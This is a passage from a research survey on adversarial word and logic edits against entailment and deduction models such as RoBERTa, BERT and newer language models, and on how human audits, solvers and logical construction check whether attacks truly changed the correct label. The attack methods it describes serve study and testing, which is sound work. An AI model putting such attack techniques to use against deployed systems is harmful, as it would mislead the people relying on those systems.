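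Earlier results on RuleTaker suggest that the victim detects most missing facts. In the single-deletion experiment by Clark and colleagues, the model identified critical sentences with an F1 score of 94%. F1 combines precision (the share of identified sentences that are critical) and recall (the share of critical sentences that the model identifies). Given the precision of 98% mentioned earlier, this implies a recall of about 90%, so the model missed roughly one critical deletion in ten. An attacker that learns where these failures occur can make them look much more common than they are under random deletion.

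Victims also tended to accept a query if the same statement appeared as a condition in a rule. In the printed attack, one new rule begins "If Fiona is round and Dave is big", and the victim wrongly accepts "Dave is big". Gaskell and colleagues use this attack to illustrate the pattern, but another new rule has "Dave is big" as its conclusion and depends on facts that the attack deleted. Either rule may have misled the victim, and deleting one at a time would help to identify the cause.

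Victims also had trouble distinguishing rules about "someone", such as "if someone is happy then they like John" and "if someone is happy then Anne likes John". LAVA could not exploit this weakness because it creates only rules about named individuals, so the reported success rates do not measure all of the victims' weaknesses. Even so, Gaskell and colleagues think shortcuts play a minor role in the victims' performance, because a model that relied on them heavily would have failed more often.

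### Retraining and unfamiliar rules

Retraining raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on attacked examples from 71.4% to 96.9%. These examples evidently include unsuccessful attacks, since 71.4% is 100% minus LAVA's success rate of 28.6%. Retraining also raised DistilRoBERTa's accuracy from 47.5% to 85.4% on attacked examples and from 75.7% to 89.1% on the original ones.

Gaskell and colleagues tested the retrained victims on edits from the same attacker that had produced their new training data. They did not train a new attacker against these victims, so the experiment does not show how well the victims would resist one. It also lacks a comparison with victims given the same amount of extra training on original examples alone. That comparison would be particularly useful for DistilRoBERTa, which had the most room to improve.

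Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with LAVA's rules. Gaskell and colleagues say their templates keep the edited texts close to the language of the original data. But in RuleTaker's generator, as Clark and colleagues describe it, the first condition of a rule is about a named individual only 20% of the time and about "someone" otherwise. All of LAVA's new rules are about named individuals, and an attack adds 2.3 of them on average. Some of the victim's errors may therefore come from the unusual mix of sentences rather than a failure of deduction. Random edits add the same kind of rule but rarely succeed, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain LAVA's results.

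The synthetic data also limit how far the success rates generalize. RuleTaker's formulas make the recomputed labels precise, but its short sentences and small vocabulary are unlike ordinary prose. The rates apply to models trained on this dataset and attacked with these edits, and do not estimate how often language models in general fail at deduction.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of LAVA on language models from 2025 or 2026. Several newer studies test related failures, but none combines a trained attacker with recomputed labels.

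*Conflict-Aware Fusion* comes closest to testing whether models keep an answer after an essential premise is removed. BERT and two small language models failed most problems that lacked an essential rule. GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, scored 81.8% on these problems, compared with 78.9% on the originals. The open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 58.0% to 36.0%. Not every model fails this way, although these problems all come from a single template.

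The same study used a solver's answers as a training reward, much as LAVA does, but to improve the model instead of attacking it. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to respond identically to logically equivalent rules reduced its accuracy after essential deletions from 100% to 59%. Further training that rewarded the model for matching the solver's answers restored it to 100%. The solver's labels change only when an edit affects the answer, so they can teach a model to respond to those edits and ignore harmless rewordings. The training data included the same kinds of changes as the test, so the perfect score does not show that the model can handle other kinds.

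*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* tested eight models released between February and April 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each problem is a small Prolog program with a provable query. The researchers made a second version of each problem by altering one necessary fact so that the proof fails, and verified both labels with a Prolog interpreter. The change resembles LAVA's deletion of a fact at the start of a proof, except that no attacker chooses the fact.

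At proof depths similar to RuleTaker's, the models rarely missed the change. Four open models averaged 97.8% accuracy at depth 4. Half of the queries were unprovable, so even if every error came from that half, the models overlooked the altered fact in only about 4.5% of them. Their average fell to 77% in another test at the same depth with much longer programs.

As proofs got deeper, most models increasingly answered that a provable query could not be proved, which is the opposite of the mistake LAVA's victim model made. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of 100 provable queries, stating that something in the program was missing or unsupported.

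This tendency makes correct answers to label-flipping edits less informative. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the unprovable queries at depth 22, but it identified the altered fact in its reasoning summary in only 34 cases. In 21 others, it blamed a provable fact. A relabeled success rate would count all 84 answers as correct, although a model that always answered "unprovable" would do even better on these queries. Detecting this bias requires results for matching provable queries.

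In *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025) added negations to premises, for example changing "all men are mortal" to "all men are immortal". They reversed the labels by rule, without a solver. Across seven language models, accuracy fell by 12 to 13 percentage points on average, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 80% to 68% when it reasoned step by step. Many of the new premises contradict common knowledge, unlike RuleTaker's invented facts, so the decline may reflect a tendency to reject false premises as well as weak deduction.

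An unchanged answer is hard to interpret without recomputed labels. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether cases complied with a regulation or platform policy, then deleted the rule's text. On average, only 5.3% of the verdicts changed. The models could have ignored the rule, but they might also have known it from training, or the case description might have made the verdict obvious. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged verdict is not necessarily wrong.

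They tried to isolate cases where the rule mattered by selecting those that a model answered correctly with the rule and incorrectly without it. But they judged both answers against the original label, which may no longer be correct once the rule is removed. A solver could check the label only if someone first translated the regulations and cases into formulas. RuleTaker's generator makes that step unnecessary.

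## Human audits of attacks on sentence pairs

The sentences in SNLI and MNLI have no underlying formulas, so researchers usually ask people whether an edit changed the correct answer. Every such audit has found invalid attacks. For TextFooler, which swaps important words for near-synonyms, estimates of the share of successful attacks that are invalid range from 7% to about 96%, mainly because researchers asked their judges different questions. Many audits also used film reviews or news stories instead of entailment pairs.

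### An audit of 967 apparent failures

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) report the largest recent audit in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. Metamorphic testing is a software engineering method for when nobody knows the correct output. The tester only needs to know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, and the test reports a violation if they don't compare that way. For example, a paraphrased sentence pair should get the same answer as the original.

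Cho and colleagues used 36 kinds of edit and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, three language models from 2023 and 2024. The tests covered entailment, sentiment, question answering and relation extraction, which means identifying how two things in a text are related. Violations were reported in 18% of all tests and in 17% of the 200,987 tests on SNLI, the entailment dataset. In one SNLI example, GPT-4 switched from "neutral" to "entailment" after a paraphrase. Its first answer was right, because the man described in the premise could have been playing at home rather than performing.

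To find out how many violations were real faults, Cho and colleagues examined 967 of them, taking three at random from nearly every combination of model, task and edit. They judged 62% to be real faults. Faulty edits were the most common cause of false alarms. Some changed the text too much, such as a simulated typing error that turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, while others changed it too little in tests that expected a different answer.

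Cho and colleagues do not give a separate percentage for SNLI, but they rule out one cause of false alarms there. In question answering, the similarity score used to compare free-text answers sometimes failed to match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown. SNLI has only three possible answers, which a program can compare exactly, so almost all of its false alarms must have come from faulty edits.

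The 62% figure gives each kind of edit equal weight, regardless of how many violations it caused, so it does not estimate the share of real faults among all violations. The edits also did not depend on the model's answers. An attack that keeps searching until the answer changes would probably produce a higher share of invalid successes.

Repeating tests does not solve the problem of faulty edits. Cho and colleagues took all 99,099 tests that had reported a violation and ran each one nine more times. Of the violations they had judged real, 21% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty edits. A model tends to repeat a correct answer to a question that the edit has changed, whereas it may not repeat a mistake. Keeping only the most stable failures on SNLI would therefore probably increase the share of invalid ones.

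### What AdvGLUE filtered out

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a benchmark known as AdvGLUE from attacks on GLUE, a collection of language tests. GLUE includes MNLI and RTE, an older entailment dataset with only two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment". Wang and colleagues wanted attacks that were both valid and effective against several models, so they put the successes of eight automatic attacks through four filters:

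1. **Transfer:** An example that fooled one of three models also had to fool the other two.
2. **Fidelity:** A word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. For attacks that rewrote whole sentences, Wang and colleagues kept the versions that scored as most similar to the original.
3. **Consensus:** At least four of five crowdworkers had to choose the same label.
4. **Label:** That label had to match the original one.

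Filtering lowered the average attack success rate from 65.5% to 3.8% on MNLI and from 71.4% to 6.9% on RTE. The filtered rates are shares of all examples that the models answered correctly before the attack.

The researchers estimate that 60 to 80% of the examples failed the first two filters, before any annotator saw them. Of the rest, they removed 30 to 40% because the annotators disagreed and 20 to 30% because the label had changed. The abstract suggests that over 90% of the successes were invalid, since it states that around 90% of the examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. But the early filters also removed attacks for poor transfer, which does not make an attack invalid. A harmless typo that fools only BERT still causes a real error.

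Wang and colleagues also publish the losses at each stage for the five word-level attacks. On MNLI, the automatic filters removed 81% of these attacks' successes. Of the remainder, 45% had no clear label, 26% had a changed label and 29% passed. On RTE, the corresponding shares were 32%, 26% and 42%. The following table breaks down the MNLI examples that reached the annotators:

| Attack | Type of edit | No clear label | Changed label | Passed |
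|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Misspellings | 28% | 7% | 65% |
| SememePSO | Words with related dictionary meanings | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| TextFooler | Near-synonyms | 58% | 19% | 22% |
| BERT-ATTACK | Words that BERT predicts from the context | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| CompAttack | A combination of the above | 42% | 41% | 17% |

Misspellings passed human review far more often than the other edits, because a reader can usually recognize the intended word. In one valid example, the premise and hypothesis both mention "matching programs". When the attack changed "matching" to "mathcing" in the premise, the models' predictions changed from entailment to contradiction.

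These shares may not hold for all successful attacks. The transfer filter favors edits that change the correct label, because several good models will all respond to such a change. The fidelity filter probably has the opposite effect, since it removes the heaviest edits. If the examples the annotators saw were typical, about 20% of the word-level attacks on MNLI would be valid successes, five times the 4% that passed all four filters.

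The annotators' standard was also strict. When Wang and colleagues tested them on 100 unedited MNLI examples, the majority vote matched the official label only 85% of the time, so about 15% or more of these examples would have failed the last two filters. Still, the edits clearly made the labels harder to judge. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (chance level) to 1 (everyone agrees), was 0.62 for unedited MNLI examples but 0.33 for edited ones that had not yet gone through the human filters.

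The final benchmark still exposed weaknesses in DeBERTa, a language model that none of the attacks had targeted. DeBERTa scored 91% on MNLI but 58% on the AdvGLUE version, which also includes difficult examples written by people.

### Raising the similarity threshold

A year earlier, Morris and colleagues had asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether edits to film and business reviews preserved the meaning. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.3 and those of a second attack 2.7, both below the researchers' threshold for acceptability, 4 ("agree"). Earlier studies had often asked whether the two texts were "similar". Morris and colleagues argue that this question is too lenient because people may call two texts similar if they differ by only a few words.

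They then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum similarity between an old word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20% on all five datasets they tested. On SNLI it fell from 94.5% to 7.2%, and on MNLI from 95.1% to 14.8%.

However, people helped set these thresholds using reviews, and nobody judged the edited SNLI and MNLI pairs. The drop could therefore come from losing valid attacks as well as invalid ones. It also depends heavily on the word-similarity threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed only that threshold, the success rate on MNLI rose from 14% to 83%.

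A high threshold doesn't guarantee that an edit preserves the label in an entailment test. One successful edit from the stricter attack replaced "film" with "films" in a negative review, which remained negative. The same edit can change an entailment label, because "The films are over" entails "More than one film is over" but "The film is over" does not.

### Keeping the label or keeping the meaning

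Three later audits tested only sentiment or topic classification, but they show how much an audit's results depend on what the judges have to decide.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues had 43 crowdworkers attack a sentiment model by changing words in 170 film reviews. They told the workers to preserve the meaning and grammar, and showed them the model's prediction after each round of changes. The workers fooled the model on 49% of the reviews. The researchers also ran four automatic attacks on the same reviews and asked other people to rate the sentiment of all the edited texts.

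Only 58% of the workers' successful edits kept the original sentiment, compared with 82 to 93% for the automatic attacks, with TextFooler the highest. When the workers failed to fool the model, 90% of their edits kept the sentiment, although the same people followed the same instructions in both cases. This supports the earlier argument that searching for edits that change the model's answer tends to select edits that also change the correct answer.

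Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, judged TextFooler and three other attacks much more harshly. They used news topics and business reviews, but showed their judges single word swaps, some with a few words of context, instead of asking them to label texts. The judges rated from 1 to 7 whether each swap preserved the meaning, and a swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). In context, about 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid, but only 3% of BAE's, an attack that uses BERT's predictions as replacements.

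Hauser and colleagues called an attack valid only if all its swaps were valid. If *v* is the share of valid swaps and *p*(*i*) is the probability that an attack makes *i* swaps, the estimated share of valid attacks is

Σ *p*(*i*) · *v*^*i*.

With *v* = 0.24, an attack that makes one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one that makes two has a 6% chance, and one that makes three has a 1% chance. Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successes were valid and only about 1% of BAE's. The formula assumes that the swaps are independent. They think this makes the estimates too high, because people are less likely to accept several changes in one sentence.

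Their 4% for TextFooler and the 93% from Mozes and colleagues are compatible, because an edit can change a sentence's meaning without changing the label of the whole text. In one film review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". The raters still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest was so negative.

An SNLI premise is usually a single sentence, so it may contain nothing else that preserves the label. The same swap would break the entailment from "It was one of the dullest movies" to "The movie was dull". The 93% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for entailment. The 4% figure is probably too pessimistic, because an edit can change the premise's meaning without changing the label.

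Such figures are easier to interpret when people also label unedited texts. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge the sentiment of reviews, some unedited and some edited by one of nine attacks. The participants agreed with the original label on 88.8% of the unedited texts and 71.9% of the edited ones. The edits therefore account for only about 17 of the 28.1 percentage points of disagreement on edited texts.

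People chose the original label for 85.9% of the texts edited by TextFooler, which was not significantly different from the share for unedited texts. For BAE and another attack, CLARE, the share was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and whether people chose the original label, so limiting that number would not have solved the problem.

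### Edited claims in fact-checking

Fact-checking is closer to entailment, because a system must decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), a trained annotator compared 690 reworded claims with the evidence, 30 for each of 23 persuasion techniques. Repetition preserved the correct label in 29 of 30 claims. Loaded language preserved it in 27, and the other three could no longer be settled from the evidence, which is like a change to "neutral". The researchers kept fifteen techniques, which preserved the label for 90.2% of the claims.

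By contrast, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that human judges found only 7% of the attack's edited texts kept their original meaning, while 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsensical. The attack deleted words or replaced them with a language model's predictions, which were sometimes antonyms. Another factor may be that 96% of the judged texts targeted a model trained to resist attacks. Such a model makes fewer real errors, so a search is more likely to succeed by changing the meaning.

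Recent papers on new attacks still rely on limited checks. For *LBA* (2026), ten volunteers judged the sentiment of edited versions of 50 film reviews from each of two datasets. *RL-ATTACK* uses the original labels for its entailment results. It edits only the hypothesis, to match earlier studies, so these results do not cover attacks that change the context.

### Models that keep their scores without nouns

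Some edits leave a sentence pair without a clear label. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the premises and hypotheses of MNLI. The same edit would turn the SNLI premise "Two dogs are running through a field" into "Two are running through a", and the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" into "There are outdoors". A reader could not tell whether the second follows from the first. In earlier experiments of this kind, people found many edited pairs difficult or impossible to label.

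Models nevertheless continued to give many of the original answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measure how much of a model's advantage over guessing remains:

*R* = 100 · (*s*_edited − *c*) / (*s*_original − *c*).

Here *s* is the model's score before or after the edit and *c* is the score expected from guessing, which is 33.3% for three labels. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8%, so it kept 39.5/54.5, or 72%, of its advantage over guessing.

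All the systems that answered directly, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept between 36% and 72% of their advantage on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, dropped less, from 43% on MNLI to 38% on ANLI, but the researchers tested it on only 400 examples per task.

This is probably because many of the labels can be guessed from the remaining words. MNLI's crowdworkers often used words such as "not" and "never" when writing contradictions. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses, with their nouns intact, was right 54% of the time on MNLI, compared with 42 to 43% on ANLI.

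Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether the models had memorized MNLI by creating new pairs from sentences added to Wikipedia since September 2026. Two language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and others without the best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels, usually with only one person per pair.

All eight language models kept more of their advantage on the pairs in MNLI's style (50 to 75%) than on those without the cues (37 to 57%). When the researchers kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", all seven models they tested this way kept more of their advantage on the pairs without the cues. The models could not have memorized these new pairs, so the cues probably explain the difference.

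The score against the old labels therefore mostly measures how well the leftover words predict the crowdworker's intended label, not whether a model can work out what follows from the edited premise. RoBERTa would look fairly robust by the usual attack statistics because it kept so many of its answers. A model that answered "neutral" whenever the text had become unintelligible would look much worse, since about two-thirds of MNLI pairs were originally labeled something else.

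### What people can and cannot check

Human judges understand ordinary word meanings, but a solver can use those meanings only if someone writes them into the formulas. After a synonym swap in a RuleTaker theory, the solver may compute a different label even though a human judge would say the correct answer is the same. A model that changes its answer would then match the solver's label, but the judge would mark it wrong.

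Having several judges label the same text can also show that it has no clear label. In AdvGLUE, this was a more common reason for rejecting an MNLI example than a changed label. A solver would not detect this ambiguity, because it works from a formula that already fixes one reading of the text. Measuring ambiguity requires more than one judgment per example, but Cho and colleagues divided their 967 violations among three judges, and the persuasion study used one annotator per claim.

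People are much less reliable when the answer depends on a long proof. Gaskell and colleagues, for example, overlooked a second proof. SNLI pairs average about 20 words, whereas a RuleTaker context can have 25 sentences. Adding more judges would not help if they all missed the same proof.

Human audits are also hard to scale. Cho and colleagues inspected only about 1% of the violations they found. In tests by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler queried the victim model an average of 77 times per film review, and a genetic-algorithm attack queried it more than 3,200 times. People cannot realistically label every candidate, so they usually judge only the final edit. A solver can check every candidate if the dataset includes formulas.

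## Edits whose correct label is known by construction

Researchers can restrict an attack to edits whose effect on the label they have proved in advance, instead of having a human judge or a solver determine the correct label afterward. If they replace a premise with a logically equivalent one, for instance, the premises are true in exactly the same situations as before, so the label cannot change. One proof covers every example the edit applies to, so researchers don't need to run a solver on each one. The proof concerns only the logic, so someone still has to check that the edited English expresses it.

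### Sentence pairs and natural logic

Two early designs applied this idea, one to rules in 2022 and the other to sentence pairs in 2023, and a third combined the two. NatLogAttack, by Zheng and Zhu, is based on natural logic, which infers how two sentences are related from how their words are related, without translating them into formulas. It recognizes seven relations between expressions, including equivalence, entailment in either direction, and alternation, which holds between words such as "cat" and "dog" that cannot both apply to the same thing.

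The attack edits only the hypothesis. It uses the current label and the target label to look up how the new hypothesis must relate to the old one. To keep an entailment, for example, the new hypothesis must be equivalent to the old one or weaker. A parser then works out which change to each word would produce that relation, accounting for negation, which reverses the effect of substituting a broader or narrower word. A dictionary database and a language model supply the candidates, and the program keeps up to 100 of the most natural-sounding ones. It tries them on the victim model one by one until the model gives a wrong answer or the program reaches the limit of 500 attempts per pair.

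In one label-preserving attack, the premise is "The purple alien did not throw balls" and the hypothesis is that the alien did not throw tennis balls. The attack adds "on her cellphone" to the hypothesis. Because of the "not", adding detail makes the hypothesis weaker, so it still follows from the premise. RoBERTa correctly answered entailment before the edit but changed its answer afterward. The edited sentence is odd enough to confuse a human reader too.

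The premise "She's wearing a nice big hat" entails the hypothesis "She's wearing a nice hat". A label-flipping attack inserts "straw" before "hat" in the hypothesis. The correct label becomes neutral, because the hat in the premise may not be straw, but RoBERTa still predicts entailment.

Another published attack shows that a label assigned by construction can be wrong. The premise is that many aliens drank some coke, and the attack changes the hypothesis from "Many aliens drank some soda" to "Many aliens drank some alcohol". Zheng and Zhu label the new pair a contradiction, but aliens who drank coke may also have drunk alcohol, so strictly speaking the pair is neutral. RoBERTa predicts entailment, which is wrong under either label.

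Zheng and Zhu did not rely on the construction alone. At least three crowdworkers labeled each edited pair, and an attack counted as successful only if the victim was wrong and most of the workers chose the intended label. They applied the same standard to five earlier attacks. The following table shows the success rates of label-preserving attacks on BERT:

| Dataset | NatLogAttack | Best of the five earlier attacks |
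|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 35.7% | 34.5% |
| MNLI | 39.7% | 37.4% |
| SICK | 43.6% | 32.2% |
| MED | 56.9% | 47.3% |

The advantage is small on SNLI and MNLI and largest on SICK, an entailment dataset, and MED, whose pairs test broader and narrower wording. In some of the earlier attacks' failures, the edit to the premise changed the correct label. For example, "Betty lives in Berlin" entails "Betty lives in Germany", but one attack changed "Berlin" to "Prague" and another to "Australia". A victim model that stops predicting entailment is correct in both cases.

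Attacks that changed the correct label from entailment to neutral succeeded against RoBERTa on 56.8% of SNLI pairs. Those that changed it from entailment to contradiction succeeded against BERT on 37.9%. The successful attacks needed very few attempts, so Zheng and Zhu conclude that models are more vulnerable when the correct label changes.

BERT's 37.9% came from attacks that needed 1.0 attempts on average, which may have another explanation. If BERT had correctly handled the first edit in most of the remaining pairs, some of the later edits should have fooled it and raised that average. It seems more likely that BERT nearly always failed to give the intended answer to the first edit, and that the crowdworkers then rejected many of the intended labels. In that case, the construction often failed to produce the intended label.

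### Inference rules as attacks

*LogicAttack* (Nakamura, Mashetty and colleagues, 2023) starts from pairs in which a premise *p* entails a hypothesis *h*, and rearranges them using rules of propositional logic, which deals with "not", "and", "or" and "if". By modus tollens, for example, "if *p* then *h*" and "not *h*" together entail "not *p*".

In their SNLI example, *p* describes an older man in a salon drape getting a haircut, and *h* is "A man gets a haircut". The new premise combines "if *p*, then *h*" with "No man gets a haircut". The new hypothesis is that no older man in a salon drape is getting a haircut. This is still an entailment whatever *p* and *h* mean, because the new premise includes the connection between them.

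Six inference rules give eight attacks of this kind, since two of the rules work in both directions. A ninth attack simply negates the hypothesis, which turns entailment into contradiction. Nakamura and colleagues tested seven models. The table shows how often four of the attacks succeeded on SNLI against RoBERTa and GPT-4:

| Attack | Correct label | RoBERTa | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus tollens | Entailment | 99.7% | 50.6% |
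| Constructive dilemma (no negations) | Entailment | 34.7% | 9.0% |
| Destructive dilemma (four negations) | Entailment | 93.6% | 18.8% |
| Negated hypothesis | Contradiction | 1.1% | 9.7% |

In a constructive dilemma, each of two premises has its own consequence, and at least one premise is true, so at least one consequence is true. A destructive dilemma reasons backward from at least one consequence being false to at least one premise being false.

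Across all nine attacks, the average success rate was 76.1% for RoBERTa and 20.0% for GPT-4. On MNLI, GPT-4's average was 41.4%. Nakamura and colleagues' printed algorithm divides the number of errors by the size of the whole evaluation set. Only about a third of SNLI pairs are entailments, so a rate of 99.7% would be impossible with that denominator. The published rates must therefore be shares of the attacked pairs.

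One shortcut could help explain why RoBERTa did well on negated hypotheses but poorly on modus tollens. Crowdworkers often used negations when writing contradictions, so a model can do well on SNLI by answering "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains "no". This gives the right answer when the attack negates the hypothesis and the wrong one after modus tollens. The shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa also failed on most attacks that had negations only in the premise.

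GPT-3 wrote the negated sentences. One of the researchers checked 500 of them and found about 98% correct. A destructive dilemma contains four negated sentences, so if mistakes are independent, about 8% of these attacks contain at least one faulty negation. That is too few to explain RoBERTa's 93.6%, but it could explain a good part of GPT-4's 18.8%.

Nakamura and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on about 9,000 of these attacks, built from 1,000 SNLI training pairs. The attack success rate fell from 56.1% to 0.7%, and accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs stayed at about 92%. But the test attacks used the same nine patterns as the training attacks. In eight of them the correct answer is always entailment, so the model could have learned to recognize the patterns without learning the logic.

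### Contrasting edits and logical paraphrases

*ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) edits generated theories of facts and rules, similar to those in RuleTaker but with three labels (true, false and unknown). One set of edits tests whether a model responds to a relevant change, and another tests whether it ignores an irrelevant one.

In one example, the premises are that Charlie is tall and that Erin is kind if Charlie is tall, so "Erin is kind" is true. If an edit changes the condition to "tall and round", the answer becomes unknown, because nothing shows that Charlie is round. Changing the condition to "tall or round" leaves the answer true.

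Further edits add a fact about whether Charlie is round, negate the rule's conclusion, or do both. With "tall and round" as the condition, the six possible versions have these labels:

| Stated about Charlie being round | Rule concludes that Erin is kind | Rule concludes that Erin is not kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unknown | Unknown |
| He is round | True | False |
| He is not round | Unknown | Unknown |

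These labels are correct only if the theory contains no other proof about Erin. Sanyal and colleagues always edit a rule that the original proof uses, but if a second proof doesn't need that rule, the old label remains correct, as in the "Mark is intelligent" example.

The paraphrases replace rules with equivalent ones. For instance, "If Charlie is tall, then Erin is kind" becomes "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall". Other paraphrases merge two rules that share a condition or a conclusion.

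For each theory, Sanyal and colleagues calculate a weighted F1 score from a model's answers to the original and its edited versions. This score heavily penalizes giving the same answer every time. A model that answered "true" to the original Charlie theory and to all six edited versions in the table would be right in two of seven cases but would score only 0.13.

The largest model they trained, T5-11B, scored 0.94 on new problems of the kind it had trained on, 0.83 on the paraphrases and 0.61 on the contrasting edits. Three computer science students, who labeled 30 theories from each subset, scored 0.91 on the paraphrases and 0.88 on the contrasting edits. The model therefore came closer to the students' scores on edits that kept the answer the same than on edits that could change it.

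The label "unknown" seems to have been a larger problem for the models than negation, which Sanyal and colleagues conclude is the hardest operator. When they removed the label from both training and testing, RoBERTa's score rose from 0.47 to 0.83 on the contrasting edits and from 0.37 to 0.90 on the negation edits, the highest of the three subsets. Two labels are easier to guess than three, but that would not explain why negation went from hardest to easiest. The models apparently had trouble recognizing when a conclusion no longer follows, and the model that Gaskell and colleagues attacked often failed in the same way.

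### Equivalent versions of the same problem

The most extensive recent study of this kind tests whether models give the same answer to equivalent problems. Zhou and colleagues call their method LGMT, for logic-grounded metamorphic testing. It applies metamorphic testing, the approach Cho and colleagues used, to problems that exist both in English and as formulas:

1. A program rewrites a formula using a rule that preserves its meaning.
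2. A language model translates the changed formula into English, with instructions not to simplify it or reason about it.
3. The model under test answers the original and the rewritten problem separately.
4. If the two answers differ, the program reports an inconsistency.

If the old premises Γ and the new premises Γ′ are equivalent, then for any query *q*,

Γ entails *q* if and only if Γ′ entails *q*.

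The same is true of "not *q*", so the label stays the same whether it was true, false or unknown, and the test works without the original label.

In one example, a premise is that all citizens of Lawton Park, a neighborhood in Seattle, use a certain zip code. The rewritten premise is that every person either is not a citizen of Lawton Park or uses that zip code. The query is whether Tom, who lives in Lawton Park, is a citizen of Washington. The expected answer to both versions is "unknown", because no premise places Seattle in Washington.

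Zhou and colleagues defined 20 types of edit. Ten rewrite a formula, two rename people, things or attributes, five rearrange or add to the premises, and three rewrite the query. They took problems from the first-order logic datasets FOLIO, LogicNLI and ProverQA, removed LogicNLI problems with contradictory premises, and generated 76,298 pairs. They then sampled up to 200 pairs per type, for a total of 3,091. The edit type that simplifies formulas containing "true" or "false" applied to none of their problems, and four other types had 12 to 42 pairs each.

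They tested six models, asking them to reason step by step. The results fall into three groups, which add up to 100% for each model:

| Model | Right both times | Different answers | Same wrong answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.0% | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| o4-mini | 56.2% | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 55.7% | 24.7% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.4% | 25.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8% | 26.8% | 16.4% |
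| DeepSeek Reasoner | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |

The inconsistency rate ranges from 20.8% to 29.4%. The models answered 65% to 74% of the original problems correctly, so between 12.6% and 16.5% of all pairs had a correct first answer and a wrong second one. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

The type of edit made a large difference:

| Edit | Average inconsistency | Range across models |
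|---|---|---|
| Add "or" and a false statement to the query | 37.5% | 23.5–53.0% |
| Replace attributes and relations with arbitrary symbols | 34.0% | 25.0–38.5% |
| Negate the query twice | 33.4% | 28.0–47.5% |
| Rename people or things | 32.1% | 28.5–35.5% |
| Add "and" and a true statement to the query | 30.4% | 22.5–44.0% |
| Replace "if … then" with "not … or" | 26.5% | 25.0–28.5% |
| Add a combination of two premises | 22.2% | 17.5–29.5% |
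| Repeat a premise | 15.9% | 12.5–20.0% |
| Reorder the premises | 14.8% | 8.5–21.0% |
| Add an irrelevant premise | 14.8% | 8.5–21.5% |

Edits to the query caused the most inconsistency, although they can look strange. In one example, the new query is that TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one.

Even repeating a premise changed the answer about 16% of the time. Some of this may be random variation. Zhou and colleagues used the most predictable setting for four of the models, but the interfaces of o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner didn't allow it. Asking each model the identical question twice would show how often its answer changes without any edit. This could be often, since only 21% of real faults appeared every time in Cho and colleagues' reruns.

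Zhou and colleagues infer from the renaming results that models rely on familiar words instead of the logical structure. Familiar words can lead a model to wrong answers as well as right ones. In the Lawton Park problem, a model might answer "true" based on a fact learned in training, that Seattle is in Washington. If an edit replaced the place names with invented ones, the model could no longer use that fact and might correctly answer "unknown". The two answers would be inconsistent, but the mistake would be in the answer to the original problem.

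Zhou and colleagues offer LGMT as an open-source tool. According to the paper that describes it, 2,673 of the 3,091 pairs come from FOLIO, 325 from ProverQA and 93 from LogicNLI, so the inconsistency rates mostly reflect the FOLIO pairs.

The tool lets users add their own types of edit. Before accepting one, it applies the edit to five sample formulas and has the solver Z3 check that each result is equivalent to the original. It rejects the edit if any check fails or if the edit applies to none of the samples. This should catch many programming mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the edit always produces an equivalent formula. An edit that goes wrong only when a formula combines "all" and "some" in a certain order would pass if none of the five samples had that form. Running Z3 on every pair the edit produces would be a stronger check.

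### What the LGMT audit could detect

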